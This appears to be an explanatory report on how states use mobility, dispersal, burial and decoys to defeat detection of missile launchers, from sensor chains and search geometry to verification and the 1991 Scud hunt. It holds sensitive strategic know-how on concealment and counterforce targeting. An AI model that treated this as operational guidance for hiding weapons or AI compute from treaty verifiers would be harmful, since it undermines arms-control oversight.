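# Dispersal, mobility and underground construction as means of defeating detection

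## What it takes to find a hidden weapon, and three ways to prevent it

States use dispersal, mobility and underground construction to keep an adversary from finding or destroying their weapons. A mobile missile travels by truck or train, so it has no fixed location. The rock above an underground factory or missile base hides its contents from observers overhead. A dispersed force or production line occupies many small sites instead of one large one, so the others can keep working if one is lost. States often combine these methods, for instance by keeping mobile launchers in tunnels and bringing them out only to move or fire.

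States hide weapons for two main reasons. A nuclear-armed state wants enough of its missiles to survive a surprise attack so that it can retaliate, because that ability deters attackers. A state under an arms control treaty may want to keep more weapons than the treaty allows. In both cases, hiding weapons costs money and makes them harder to use. Proposed treaties to limit artificial intelligence raise a related problem, because a state might try to hide AI compute, the specialized chips and data centers that train and run AI models.

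### The chain a searcher has to complete

A search is a series of tasks, and failure at any one of them can stop it. It usually begins with a cue, which is information on where or when to look more closely, such as an intercepted radio call, a defector's report or the flash of a launch. The searcher then covers an area around the cue and detects a candidate, meaning something that may be the weapon. The searcher must next identify it, for example by telling a missile launcher from a fuel truck, and fix its position precisely enough to act on. The last steps are to act before the position or the situation changes and to check the result. A searcher who loses track of a moving weapon has to fix its position again, and may have to restart the search.

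The usual target in this literature is the transporter-erector-launcher (TEL), a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* (Vick, Moore and colleagues, 2002), a study for the US Air Force by the American policy research organization RAND, describes how the whole process of finding and attacking a TEL might work in a war with China. Infrared satellites detect a missile launch and supply rough coordinates. A controller orders an aircraft outside Chinese airspace to release a weapon that flies at eight times the speed of sound, and meanwhile points a radar satellite at the launch area to pick up any vehicle driving away. Near the launch site, the weapon slows in a hard turn and drops four smaller munitions, which search for the launcher on their own. The aim was to finish in minutes rather than hours or days. Vick, Moore and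 colleagues judged that air forces of the time could not do this routinely. Even if every step works, the process starts only after the launcher has fired a missile.

Characterization is a deeper level of identification that involves working out what a detected site or vehicle is for and what it contains. An observer can recognize a missile and still not know whether it carries a nuclear warhead. In *Is It a Nuke?*, Acton distinguishes two possible errors. A false positive mistakes a nonnuclear weapon for a nuclear one, and a false negative mistakes a nuclear weapon for a nonnuclear one.

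### The sensors, and what defeats each

Most of these sensors detect a signature, which is any observable trace that an object or activity leaves, such as heat, traffic or radio signals. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) reviews the main satellite types and the countermeasures to them.

- **Optical imagery** gives sharp pictures, but only in daylight and without much cloud (about 30% of all hours over land, on average), and camouflage or decoys can fool it.
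- **Infrared sensors** register heat, most usefully the hot exhaust of a rising missile, so a cold launcher that has not fired gives them little to work with.
- **Radar imagery** works at night and through cloud by using the radar's own motion to imitate a much larger antenna, though jammers and radar-absorbing materials degrade it.
- **Moving-target radar** picks vehicles out from the ground by the small change in frequency that their motion gives to the returning pulse, and a driver can defeat it by stopping.
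- **Signals interception** locates a transmitter by triangulation, and fails against crews who send in very short bursts, hop between frequencies or use land lines.
- **Human sources**, such as agents and defectors, can report what happens behind a locked door, but a state can limit what any one person knows, and a source can be mistaken or lie.

The more area a sensor covers, the less detail it provides. Vick and colleagues noted that wide-area radar could detect moving vehicles but had a very limited ability to tell military ones from civilian ones, while sensors sharp enough to tell a tank from a truck covered only a small area. They proposed using the sensors in sequence. Radar would monitor the roads, software would discard vehicles of the wrong dimensions, a second radar mode would image the rest, and a person would look only at those that had not been filtered out.

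Since then the first part of that sequence has become far cheaper. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied military radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers, each with a marginal cost of roughly $1 billion. Fetter and Sankaran compare them with the commercial radar satellites of the Finnish company ICEYE, which weigh 85 kilograms, cost $5–10 million and can resolve details of 25 centimeters. Each small satellite surveys about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as the large design, but hundreds or thousands of them could keep a persistent watch on the Earth's surface, leaving identification as the harder part.

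### Which link each method breaks

Mobility mainly disrupts the later links. A searcher may detect and identify a launcher, but it may have moved by the time a weapon arrives. Fetter and Sankaran give flight times of 20 to 40 minutes for intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and a launcher driving at 60 kilometers an hour covers 20 to 40 kilometers in that time. Sending new coordinates to the missile in flight would help, but the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them, for fear that an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead.

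A military can also prevent identification by using decoys, which are meant to be mistaken for the real target, or by making the real target look ordinary. Fetter and Sankaran write that in the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launcher would have looked identical to a common semi-truck from the outside and weighed about as much as a loaded one. They conclude that even the best satellite imagery could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of semi-trucks on Soviet highways.

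Burial conceals what is inside a site, including the machines, the number of missiles and the site's purpose, but it often fails to hide the site itself. Digging leaves traces, and an underground facility (UGF), meaning a tunnel, bunker or cavern complex that serves government, industry or the military, needs entrances. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* describes how private analysts used commercial imagery to find new underground facilities at a Chinese nuclear test site. Burial therefore breaks the chain at identification and characterization. It also makes the last link harder for an attacker, who may see a collapsed entrance but learn little about the hall behind it.

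Dispersal leaves each link in the chain intact but makes the searcher complete the chain many times. Small sites tend to have weaker signatures than one large site, and finding one does not necessarily reveal another. Decoys add work because the searcher has to examine and reject each one. They can be very cheap, and Fetter and Sankaran think it would be relatively simple to field hundreds of false radio transmitters for every real one.

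### Why a good sensor produces mostly false alarms

Suppose that 20 launchers are on the roads among 10,000 ordinary trucks. A sensor that observes them all flags 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags only 1% of the trucks. It will therefore flag 19 launchers and about 100 trucks, so only about 16% of its alarms (19 of 119) will be real.

Trucks outnumber launchers 500 to one, so even a system that recognizes most launchers and mistakes only a tiny share of trucks for them will produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

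Suppose a second sensor with the same error rates examines the 119 flagged vehicles. If its errors are unrelated to the first sensor's, it will keep about 18 of the 19 launchers and only one of the 100 trucks, so about 95% of the remaining alarms will be real. But each stage will have missed one of the original 20 launchers, and every further filter will lose more. The assumption of unrelated errors is also optimistic, since both sensors may well miss a launcher inside the body of a freight truck for the same reason.

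Training the software involves the same trade-off between missed launchers and false alarms. Loss and Johnson (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, pointed out that pictures of commercial trucks are abundant and pictures of mobile launchers are scarce. A program trained on these pictures can score well by labeling nearly everything a truck, and so it misses launchers. Adding artificially altered pictures of launchers would help it catch more real ones, but it would also flag more trucks that resemble the altered pictures. Their broader account of the limits of image recognition describes the software of 2019 and is no longer a reliable guide. The shortage of real launcher pictures is a separate problem, because it depends on how many launchers an adversary allows others to photograph.

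### The attacker and the verifier

These errors matter more to some searchers than to others. An attacker who wants to disarm a nuclear state needs current positions for nearly all of its weapons at about the same moment. Loss and Johnson argue that the prospect of even one surviving enemy warhead would make any leader hesitate. In the example above, if each launcher has an independent 95% chance of being flagged, the chance that the sensor flags all 20 is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. After the second look, it falls to about 13%. Real launchers share designs and hiding habits, so their chances are unlikely to be independent, and an attacker might find all of them or miss a whole class.

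Weather alone can keep optical satellites from seeing several bases at the same time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather records for two submarine bases and two bomber bases in the United States. All four were visible to optical satellites at once for less than 1% of the year, and three of the four for less than 10%. Radar satellites avoid this problem.

Analysts disagree about whether technology as a whole is removing the others. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that it is undermining states' ability to hide and protect nuclear arsenals, and they want the United States to improve its means of destroying them. *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, a book review from the Arms Control Association, quotes analysts who expect AI that merges data from many kinds of sensors to have much the same effect. Fetter and Sankaran accept that persistent surveillance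 is coming, but think a capable adversary should be able to counter it with camouflage, concealment and deception. They add that states may never use all their countermeasures in peacetime, so an attacker cannot know beforehand how well its search will work, and the run-up to a nuclear war offers little chance to learn. Better software would not obviously solve this problem, which seems more serious for a disarming strike, where no rehearsal is possible, than for a long conventional war, where a searcher can adjust within days of a failure. Loss and Johnson concede that a leader might still gamble on an imperfect search, especially a leader with too much faith in missile defenses to stop whatever survived.

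A treaty verifier has an easier task than an attacker in one respect, because it may need credible evidence of only one significant violation. If a state has hidden 20 illegal missiles and the verifier has a 10% chance of noticing each, again independently, the chance of noticing at least one is about 88%. An attacker with the same sensor would find two missiles on average and miss 18.

Verification is also held to a standard lower than perfection. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report for the US Congress, says that no treaty is "100% verifiable". The usual American test was whether the United States could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. In the 1980s the Reagan administration also wanted to detect lesser violations that might require a political response, although the report found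 the two standards quite similar in practice. A state that hides two missiles may escape detection but gain little. Hiding enough to matter gives the verifier more chances to notice, and the extra construction needed for concealment makes cheating more expensive.

Verifiers can also ask for access. They begin with national technical means (NTM), a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, but a treaty can add data exchanges, inspections on the ground and visits to suspect sites. A false alarm may therefore lead a verifier to a wasted trip or an awkward meeting, whereas it leads an attacker to fire a missile at a freight truck while the real launcher is elsewhere. A treaty can also prohibit some kinds of hiding. In the 1972 agreements on missile defenses and offensive arms, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to conceal forces in ways that would impede verification by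 NTM, though they did not specify which activities would count.

The verifier also has to prove a violation to political leaders, who must judge whether the ambiguous activity in an image breaks the treaty and whether it matters. How hard this is depends largely on what the treaty forbids. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, observe that under a complete ban a single sighting of the weapon is clear evidence of a violation. A ban also ends the training, testing and repair that could otherwise serve as cover for secret deployments. Under a numerical limit, one missile on a road doesn't prove a violation, because it may be one of the permitted ones. The verifier then has to count the whole force, which is much the same problem an attacker faces, unless the permitted missiles carry marks that would make an extra one identifiable.

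## How movement defeats a search

Attackers and verifiers both rely on sightings, but a sighting of a mobile launcher starts to go out of date as soon as the launcher drives off. Simple geometry shows how fast this happens.

### The escape circle

If a searcher reaches a launcher's last known position t hours after it left at speed v in an unknown direction, the launcher may be anywhere in a circle of radius vt, which has an area of π(vt)². At 40 kilometers an hour, the circle covers about 140 square kilometers after 10 minutes and about 3,500 after 50. The area grows with the square of the delay, so a searcher who takes five times as long has 25 times as much ground to cover.

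In practice, a launcher cannot reach most of the circle, because heavy vehicles keep to roads. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, applied this to a hypothetical American nuclear attack on 20 DF-31s, Chinese road-mobile missiles with a range of about 8,000 kilometers. He assumed that the launchers were already moving, that the United States knew all their positions when it attacked, and that its submarine-launched missiles took 14 minutes to arrive. At 40 kilometers an hour, each launcher's escape circle would cover about 270 square kilometers. China averaged only 0.17 kilometers of standard road per square kilometer, so the circle would contain about 46 kilometers of road. Li assumed that a 100-kiloton warhead would destroy any launcher within 2.875 kilometers, so one warhead would cover 5.75 kilometers of road and eight would cover all of it.

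At 20 kilometers an hour, the attacker would need two warheads per launcher, and at 90 kilometers an hour it would need 40. Li thought the higher speed would be technically challenging for such vehicles. These numbers double where the road network is so dense that the warheads have to cover the whole circle. The United States then had 1,632 warheads of this type on its submarines, enough to use 80 on each of the 20 launchers. Li concluded that movement alone would not save launchers whose starting positions the attacker knew. This result depends heavily on the small size of the force, since at 16 warheads each, 200 launchers would require 3,200 warheads, about as many as Li counted on all American submarines and land-based missiles together.

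A launcher's weight narrows the search further. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, point out that the Soviet SS-25 weighed more than 100 tons and could patrol only on certain roads and ground. A searcher who sees such a vehicle on a road can expect it to continue along that road in either direction. If the road has no junctions, a launcher moving at 40 kilometers an hour will be somewhere on a stretch of about 13 kilometers after 10 minutes. States can design missiles to avoid this problem, but doing so sacrifices performance. Li estimated that the loaded DF-31 vehicle weighed 55.7 tons, just under the Chinese limit of about 56 tons for ordinary roads, and suspected that China had accepted a smaller warhead and a shorter range to stay under that limit.

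The search also shrinks if crews shelter only in tunnels, under bridges or at prepared sites, because a searcher who has mapped those places can check them and ignore the ground between. If 12 shelters are within reach, the searcher has only 12 places to check, however large the circle is. The owner can respond by preparing more shelters than the searcher can check in time.

### What a searching aircraft can expect to find

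When the searcher has no good cue, a standard formula for random search gives the chance of success:

P = 1 − exp(−wvt/A)

P is the probability of finding the launcher, w is the width of the strip the sensor sees, v is the sensor's speed (not the launcher's), t is the search time, and A is the area that may contain the launcher. The product wvt is the area the sensor sweeps. The formula holds if the launcher is equally likely to be anywhere in A, the sensor spots it on every pass, and the sensor's path is random, so it sometimes covers the same ground again.

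An aircraft that sees a strip 5 kilometers wide and flies at 500 kilometers an hour sweeps 1,250 square kilometers in 30 minutes. That is a realistic time for a launcher to be in the open. In a Chinese exercise that Li cites, a crew began preparing a missile at 9:58 and launched it at 10:25. If the launcher could be anywhere in 75,000 square kilometers, an area about the size of Panama, the aircraft would cover one-sixtieth of the area and have about a 1.7% chance of finding it. Sixty such aircraft would have a 63% chance, and it would take about 180 to reach 95%, because they would increasingly search ground that another aircraft had already covered.

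A cue helps by making A much smaller, but only if the searcher arrives quickly. The same aircraft sweeps 2,500 square kilometers an hour. To cover the whole escape circle of a launcher moving at 40 kilometers an hour, it would have to arrive within about seven and a half minutes of the launcher's departure. If it arrives later, it never catches up with the growing circle, even if it never flies over the same ground twice.

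### Revisit time and broken tracks

Satellites rarely watch one place continuously, and the interval between one look and the next is called the revisit time. Fetter and Sankaran report that the American company Planet's 21 SkySat imaging satellites pass over a given target six times a day on average, and that Planet plans to raise this to as many as 30. The Congressional Budget Office's 2007 design, with 21 large radar satellites, could have imaged a chosen spot after an average wait of 7 minutes. The table shows how far a launcher moving steadily at 40 kilometers an hour could get in each interval, using Li's figure for road density.

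| Interval | Distance | Area of the circle | Roads inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes (average wait, 2007 radar design) | 5 km | 70 sq km | 12 km |
| 14 minutes (missile flight in Li's example) | 9 km | 270 sq km | 46 km |
| 48 minutes (30 satellite passes a day) | 32 km | 3,200 sq km | 550 km |
| 4 hours (6 satellite passes a day) | 160 km | 80,000 sq km | 13,700 km |

The optical figures are optimistic because they ignore night and cloud. But the satellite counts date from December 2024. By then, at least four other companies had announced constellations of small radar satellites to compete with Finland's ICEYE, so the gaps in 2026 are probably shorter.

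Continuous tracking prevents the circle from forming, but a short break can undo hours of it. If a launcher disappears among buildings for 10 minutes, several vehicles that look much the same on moving-target radar may come out on different roads, and the searcher has to identify the launcher again. American engineers planned for this in Discoverer II, a program for 24 radar satellites that Congress ended in 2000. Li writes that the software would have projected a lost vehicle's path along the road at its last known speed and started a separate track for every road leading out of each junction. After five junctions with two onward roads each, there would be 32 possible tracks for one launcher.

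Small risks of losing the target also add up. In the satellite system that Li modeled, each satellite would watch a given point for about 13 minutes before another took over, which means about 110 handovers a day. If each handover has an independent 99% chance of success, a track has only about a one-in-three chance of lasting 24 hours. An attacker would need unbroken tracks on the whole force at once. A verifier can tolerate gaps, but if a launcher moves between two looks, the verifier may count it twice or miss it.

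The owner of a mobile force therefore benefits most if it can rearrange the force faster than the searcher can update its picture. *"Shell Game" Aspects of Mobile Terminal ABM Systems* (Strauch, 1967), a RAND study, quantifies this advantage for interceptors that defend targets against missiles. In its example, an attacker fires 3,000 perfect warheads at 1,000 targets of equal value. If the attacker knows where the defender's 1,500 interceptors are, it can send each target enough warheads to overwhelm its defenses, and no target survives. If the defender can move the interceptors within the attacker's intelligence cycle, they save about 300 targets, because the attacker sends too many warheads to undefended targets and too few to well-defended ones.

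### RAND's plan for closing the gap

Vick and colleagues proposed an engagement concept intended to shorten each of these delays. They developed it partly from the 1999 war over Kosovo, where small Serb units hid in woods and among civilians. A high-altitude drone would scan a wide area with radar, then take closer images, using one imaging mode for parked vehicles and another for moving ones. Software on the drone or on a command aircraft would filter the results after each radar step.

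Controllers on the command aircraft would compare the surviving images with areas where they already suspected activity. If a target looked valid, they would ask a nearby combat aircraft to drop a small drone, which would circle low over the vehicle and send back close-up pictures. The controllers and the aircrew would weigh the risk to civilians before a controller authorized a strike. Sensors dropped on the ground could supplement the radar by detecting a vehicle's vibration and matching its engine noise against a library of recordings.

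Vick and colleagues proposed using radar satellites or stealthy drones to watch for moving missile launchers in China. They left out the close look by a small drone because they expected looser rules of engagement in such a war. After checking the radar images, a controller would order the launch of the same fast weapon that they proposed against launchers that had just fired. Even at eight times the speed of sound, the weapon would need roughly seven minutes to travel 1,000 kilometers, and a launcher moving at 40 kilometers an hour could cover nearly 5 kilometers in that time. The radar would therefore have to keep tracking the launcher and send new positions to the weapon in flight. If the radar lost the launcher early in the flight, the weapon's munitions would have to search about 70 square kilometers by themselves.

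The plan also depended on prewar work, including study of the terrain, the adversary's habits and its likely radio signals. Stanley (2006) recommended adopting the plan in *Attacking the Mobile Ballistic Missile Threat in the Post–Cold War Environment*, a US Air Force thesis, and argued that American doctrine and organization had lagged behind the technology. He wanted a permanent joint force, including intelligence agencies, that would train specifically to hunt launchers.

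### Have modern sensors ended the advantage?

Long and Green argue that scholars have exaggerated the difficulty of finding mobile missiles since the Cold War. In 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, the Reagan administration ordered an urgent program to attack such targets. According to an official history of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50–75% of the Soviet mobile force.

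The method they describe, intercepting radio messages, avoids much of the geometry above. A large mobile missile travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a support vehicle and guards, and the crews may talk to one another and to headquarters by radio. Satellites could place a transmitter only within an area several kilometers across, but the content of the messages could be more useful. If a crew reported reaching a site by its code name, analysts who had mapped the force's sites over several years would know exactly where it was. Because they would be choosing from a list of known places, the time since the last sighting would matter much less.

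Long and Green think newer tools have improved a searcher's odds further. The RQ-170, a stealthy American drone made public in 2009, can stay over an area for a long time and so leaves no gap between visits. Engineers have made ground sensors small enough to pass for rocks, and a system first used in Iraq combines intercepts from the ground, aircraft and satellites in real time to locate a transmitter. Lieber and Press see a similar trend across counterforce technology and conclude that the United States should avoid reducing its nuclear arsenal.

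The usual counterexample is the failed hunt for Iraq's Scud launchers in 1991, which Long and Green consider a poor guide. American analysts had not mapped the Scuds' launch sites and hiding places before the war, and Iraqi crews communicated by land line and courier, which would be slow and risky for a nuclear force. The attackers also used conventional bombs. One nuclear warhead in Li's calculations covers nearly 6 kilometers of road, which supports Long and Green's last point because it makes up for considerable uncertainty about a launcher's position.

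The public evidence shows that the United States made a large and serious effort to find mobile missiles, but not how many launchers it could have located on a given day. Censors removed two full pages on mobile missiles from the NSA history. In *Article Review 41*, a largely admiring review, Ross (2015) predicted that opponents would object to how often Long and Green rely on words such as "likely" and "could have". Long and Green take no position on whether a disarming strike would have worked, and they stress that learning a missile force's habits takes time.

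Li's case for mobility depends on hiding launchers in peacetime. In his second scenario, China occasionally moves a few DF-31s to new sites, without their warheads and in weather too bad for optical satellites to see through. The United States tries to follow them with 21 radar satellites orbiting at 1,000 kilometers. Li gave the radar a range of 2,800 kilometers and said it could detect anything moving toward or away from it at more than 2.4 kilometers an hour. The radar cannot detect targets almost directly below the satellite, and buildings and hills block it at low angles. On a street with three-story buildings 3 meters from the launcher, the radar can detect the launcher only when the satellite is between 51 and 70 degrees above the horizon, which Li put at less than a quarter of the possible viewing angles. A road between hills gives the radar a slightly better view, and a road with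 trees on both sides gives it almost none. A driver can also escape moving-target radar by stopping or by traveling at right angles to the beam.

Fetter and Sankaran report similarly incomplete coverage for the Congressional Budget Office's design, which also had 21 satellites. The system could have imaged a given area at one-meter resolution 20–40% of the time. It could have watched for moving vehicles 40–67% of the time, but only for fairly fast ones and only under the most optimistic assumptions. Raising average imaging coverage to 75% would have taken 88 satellites, or 300 at 10-centimeter resolution. Building the 21 satellites and operating them for 20 years would have cost $66–95 billion.

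Cheap satellites weaken this argument considerably. About 2,100 small commercial radar satellites could survey as much ground as the original 21, for roughly $10–20 billion excluding launch. They would also observe from more directions, making it harder for a driver to hide behind buildings by choosing the right side of the street. Trees, decoys and disguised launchers would still hinder detection. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation specialist in California, questioned in Inside Science whether the United States could reliably combine so much satellite data and deliver it in time to act. Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* likewise concludes that technology does not yet threaten road-mobile missiles.

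Long and Green accept Li's analysis of radar but object that he considered no other sensor. Roadside trees do not hide a truck from a vibration sensor beside the road, or its crew's radio from an antenna. This is a fair objection to relying on Li's model alone. But it gives much more support to the claim that the United States could find some launchers than to the claim that it could find all of them at once, especially in China, where the drone routes Long and Green propose would have to avoid dense air defenses.

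Movement protects only the launchers that have left their bases. Fetter and Sankaran warn that satellites unable to follow launchers on the road might still detect a force preparing to leave. In a crisis, an attacker who saw those preparations might decide to strike before the launchers dispersed. An owner can reduce this danger by always keeping some launchers on patrol, but every patrol gives an observer another chance to learn the routes.

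## The hunt for Iraq's Scud launchers in 1991

Iraq had dispersed most of its mobile missile force from its bases by late August 1990, the month it invaded Kuwait and more than four months before an American-led coalition began bombing on 17 January 1991. The date of the dispersal comes from *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM* (1991), a partly censored assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. The hunt for the launchers was the first air campaign against a mobile ballistic missile force, according to *Gulf War Air Power Survey, Volume IV* (1993), part of a large study that the U.S. Air Force commissioned after the war.

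The missiles were Scuds, a Soviet type that Iraq had modified to fly about 650 kilometers by adding fuel and shrinking the warhead. About half would miss their target by more than 1.5 to 2 kilometers, but they could still hit a city. Lieutenant General Charles Horner, who commanded the American air forces in the war, called the Scud "a lousy weapon", according to a later U.S. Department of Defense paper. Iraq fired 88 of them, 42 at Israel and nearly all the rest at Saudi Arabia (other counts differ by one or two). The RAND study *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (Rosenau, 2001) explains that Saddam Hussein hoped to provoke Israel into joining the war, which might have driven the Arab states out of the coalition.

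### From one hiding place to the next

Between launches, Iraqi crews parked in gullies, dry riverbeds, culverts, highway underpasses and aircraft shelters, and in pens that Iraq had built along its western highways. Some launchers were eight-wheeled Soviet vehicles, and others were launch rails on a trailer pulled by an ordinary Saab-Scania truck. They traveled with fuel trucks and with missile carriers disguised as civilian buses.

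Orders arrived by secure land line and possibly by courier, so the coalition had little radio traffic to intercept. After dark, the crew drove to a launch point, usually near a paved road. Soviet crews took up to 90 minutes to set up and fire, but Rosenau reports that the Iraqis had learned to do it in under half an hour during their war with Iran. Coalition planners, he adds, did not know this. The crews also avoided radio transmissions from the missile that might have revealed it before launch.

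Iraqi crews could not hide the launches themselves. American infrared satellites detected all 88, and a British soldier recalled that the fireball was visible from 30 miles away. The crews therefore fired mostly in darkness, when the flash would help a pilot least. The Survey counted 71 such launches, or 81%, and the few in daylight came shortly after dawn.

After firing, the crew drove off and might have the launcher under another bridge within ten minutes. *Scud War, Round Three* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1992) reported that a launcher could travel five miles in that time, leaving an aircraft a circle of 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometers) to search.

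Decoys and ordinary traffic gave the crews further cover. Some of the decoys were good copies from East Germany. The DIA attributed the large number of false targets partly to the decoys and partly to Iraq's habit of operating among many other vehicles. A tanker truck looked much like a launcher on radar and infrared sensors.

The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey, Volume II* (1993) lists three assumptions behind the American plan, all of which were wrong. Planners expected Iraq to fire first from its fixed launchers, of which it had 28 in the west. They assumed that mobile crews, if Iraq used them, would need several hours to prepare to fire and would give themselves away as Soviet units in Europe did. They also did not expect decoys to make finding the launchers much harder. In the first four days, aircraft flew several hundred sorties (single flights by single aircraft) against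 Scud targets, many of them against fixed sites that Iraq never used.

Kipphut (2003), in *Crossbow and Gulf War Counter-Scud Efforts*, blames this partly on a failure to study the Second World War. After the Allies bombed Germany's permanent launch sites for V-1 and V-2 missiles, the Germans switched to small, camouflaged ones. They averaged just over 80 launches a day in the summer of 1944. The parallel is limited, however, because the Allies never tried to hit the mobile V-2 launchers, according to the Survey.

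### What the analysts got right

Analysts did much better at predicting where Iraq would fire from. Before the war, they modeled the modified Scud's range, and the DIA used the results to draw arcs 580 to 620 kilometers from the likely targets. Each band covered about an eighth of the area within 620 kilometers of its target, and most of it lay outside Iraq.

The method worked because Iraq fired at close to maximum range throughout the war. The U.S. Air Force survey offers two explanations but says neither can be proved. Crews may have burned all the fuel to keep the missile from becoming unstable on its way down, or they may have used the same settings every time because it was faster. If the second explanation is right, crews shortened their exposure by reusing the settings but also made it easier for the coalition to work out where to look.

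By the end of the first week, the DIA could see that Iraq was using a fairly small number of "launch baskets". In the southeast, these largely matched launch points that analysts had plotted before the war from old imagery and human sources. Long and Green's objection that nobody had mapped the launch sites beforehand is therefore too broad, although it holds for the west, where analysts made the match only after the fighting began. Some of the prewar work was wasted because the air campaign's planners did not know that DIA analysts had marked likely launch areas from satellite images and a study of the terrain.

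Western Iraq alone covers about 29,000 square miles (75,000 square kilometers), the same area as in the earlier random-search example. The baskets were smaller, but the DIA concluded that they were still too large for aircraft to search effectively, and that future success would depend on narrowing such areas further.

### Aircraft over the baskets

The coalition tried to save time by keeping aircraft over the baskets around the clock. At night, F-15E fighter-bombers with ground-imaging radar and infrared targeting pods patrolled the west, and F-16s patrolled the southeast. By day, pairs of A-10 attack aircraft followed the roads in both areas while their pilots searched with binoculars. The patrols normally flew at 12,000 to 15,000 feet to stay above effective antiaircraft fire. The Survey estimates that the hunt took up about a quarter of the F-15Es in the theater and a quarter of the F-16s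 that had the night-targeting system.

Sources give different totals for the effort, partly because they count different things. Thomas Keaney and Eliot Cohen counted roughly 1,500 strikes on targets connected with Iraq's ballistic missiles, according to a passage from the Survey's summary report reprinted in *weapons*, a page from the American public television program FRONTLINE. Air & Space Forces Magazine gave 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, and Kipphut put the number of planned anti-Scud sorties at about 4,750. Many patrols found no launcher and bombed a prearranged target before going home.

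Keaney and Cohen write, in the passage FRONTLINE reprints, that "Scud launches were visually observed by orbiting strike aircraft" on 42 occasions. The crews could see the target well enough to attack it in only eight of those cases.

Rosenau cites the same figures but writes that the pilots sighted mobile launchers, not launches, on the 42 occasions. A pilot who sees a launch has seen a flash, perhaps many miles away, and still has to find the vehicle, so the original wording means that crews usually failed to find the launcher after seeing the flash. If Rosenau's wording is right, they found a launcher 42 times and failed to attack it 34 times, which would suggest that their sensors were much better, and their aim much worse, than the original wording implies.

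In a prewar test, crews in the same types of aircraft later used in the hunt found a launcher less than half the time, even with its exact coordinates. They could hardly find it at all unless the missile was upright, according to a blog post by secretaryrofdefenserock in *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, which compares the hunt with the 2026 campaign against Iran's missiles. In Iraq, the first aircraft to join the hunt, three AC-130 gunships, met low cloud over the search area, and their crews rated the effort "zero percent effective".

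Planners then shifted from attacking launchers to attacking places where they might hide. From about 23 January, aircraft bombed culverts, overpasses and bridges whether or not anyone had seen a Scud nearby. They also scattered mines around suspected hiding places, some with magnetic fuzes for use against vehicles and others with tripwires for use against people. From 19 February, B-52s dropped cluster bombs over the baskets at intervals. Attacking fixed locations avoided the problem of recognizing a vehicle, but the Survey could only speculate about what the mines achieved because it had no access to Iraqi records.

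### The search on the ground

General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander in the theater, doubted that ground troops could do any better. On 20 January he told reporters there was not much point in sending people to find "nine, maybe ten trucks" in so large an area. But Israel was threatening to send its own forces into western Iraq, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney approved American teams. They began searching on 7 February, northwest of the main road from Baghdad to Amman. Britain's Special Air Service (SAS) had been in western Iraq since about 20 January and searched an area farther south. Each area covered several thousand square miles.

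Rosenau relies mostly on British memoirs, because open sources contain little about the American missions. Helicopters brought in eight-man SAS teams at night, most of them with modified Land Rovers. The teams hid during the day and searched after dark. Fog, sandstorms and cold slowed them, the desert had few landmarks, and cloud left too little light for night-vision equipment. American teams received daily intelligence on possible targets, while the SAS depended mainly on what its men could see. One patrol that had chosen to go on foot decided the ground was too flat to hide in and insisted on flying out. Iraqi forces captured most of another patrol.

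A team that found a launcher had to call in an aircraft to attack it. The SAS sent its message to the air operations center in Riyadh, which passed it to a command aircraft, which passed it to a fighter-bomber. Rosenau puts the time from identification to attack at 50 minutes or more, while an Iraqi crew could set up and fire in less than 30. A team that saw a launcher stop at its firing point would therefore usually see it fire and leave before an aircraft attacked.

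Some SAS soldiers stopped waiting and attacked vehicles themselves with Milan antitank missiles, or ambushed convoys with mines. They also cut fiber-optic cables to isolate the Scud crews, although one historian Rosenau cites doubts that the cables had anything to do with Scuds. The Survey mentions an F-15E crew that made unplanned radio contact with someone on the ground with a British accent, who directed them to a successful strike.

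### How many launchers did the coalition destroy?

Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The U.S. Department of Defense paper attributes all 100 to aircraft. American intelligence had estimated before the war that Iraq owned about 36, so most of the claims were probably mistaken. Keaney and Cohen concluded that most, and perhaps all, of the reported launchers were decoys, tanker trucks or other things that looked like launchers. They could not confirm that fixed-wing aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers. At a press briefing in Riyadh, officers showed video of what they said was a launcher blowing up, but it was probably a fuel truck.

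This does not prove that every launcher survived. The Survey calls claims of zero losses "equally unprovable" and judges that aircraft destroyed few. That judgment is fairly credible because the Air Force paid for the study and had reason to hope for a higher number.

United Nations inspectors went to Iraq after the war to eliminate its missiles, but sources disagree on the number of mobile launchers. Iraq declared 19. According to the U.S. Air Force volume on the campaign's effects, UN teams destroyed ten and confirmed that Iraq had destroyed the other nine. Rosenau also counts 19, made up of 12 Soviet vehicles and seven Iraqi-built ones, but notes that another source gives only ten. He suspects that the higher figure includes launchers in pieces. The lower figure may be the ten that the UN destroyed itself. Moscow said it had sold Iraq 11 launchers, one fewer than Rosenau's count of Soviet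 vehicles.

Subtracting 19 from the prewar estimate of 36 leaves 17 launchers unaccounted for, but the estimate is disputed. The Pentagon later called it too low, while according to the volume on effects it was reasonably close. Schwarzkopf had spoken of 20 mobile launchers. If he was right, Iraq lost almost none. In December 1992, Robert Gates, then head of the CIA, said that Iraq still had launchers it had not declared.

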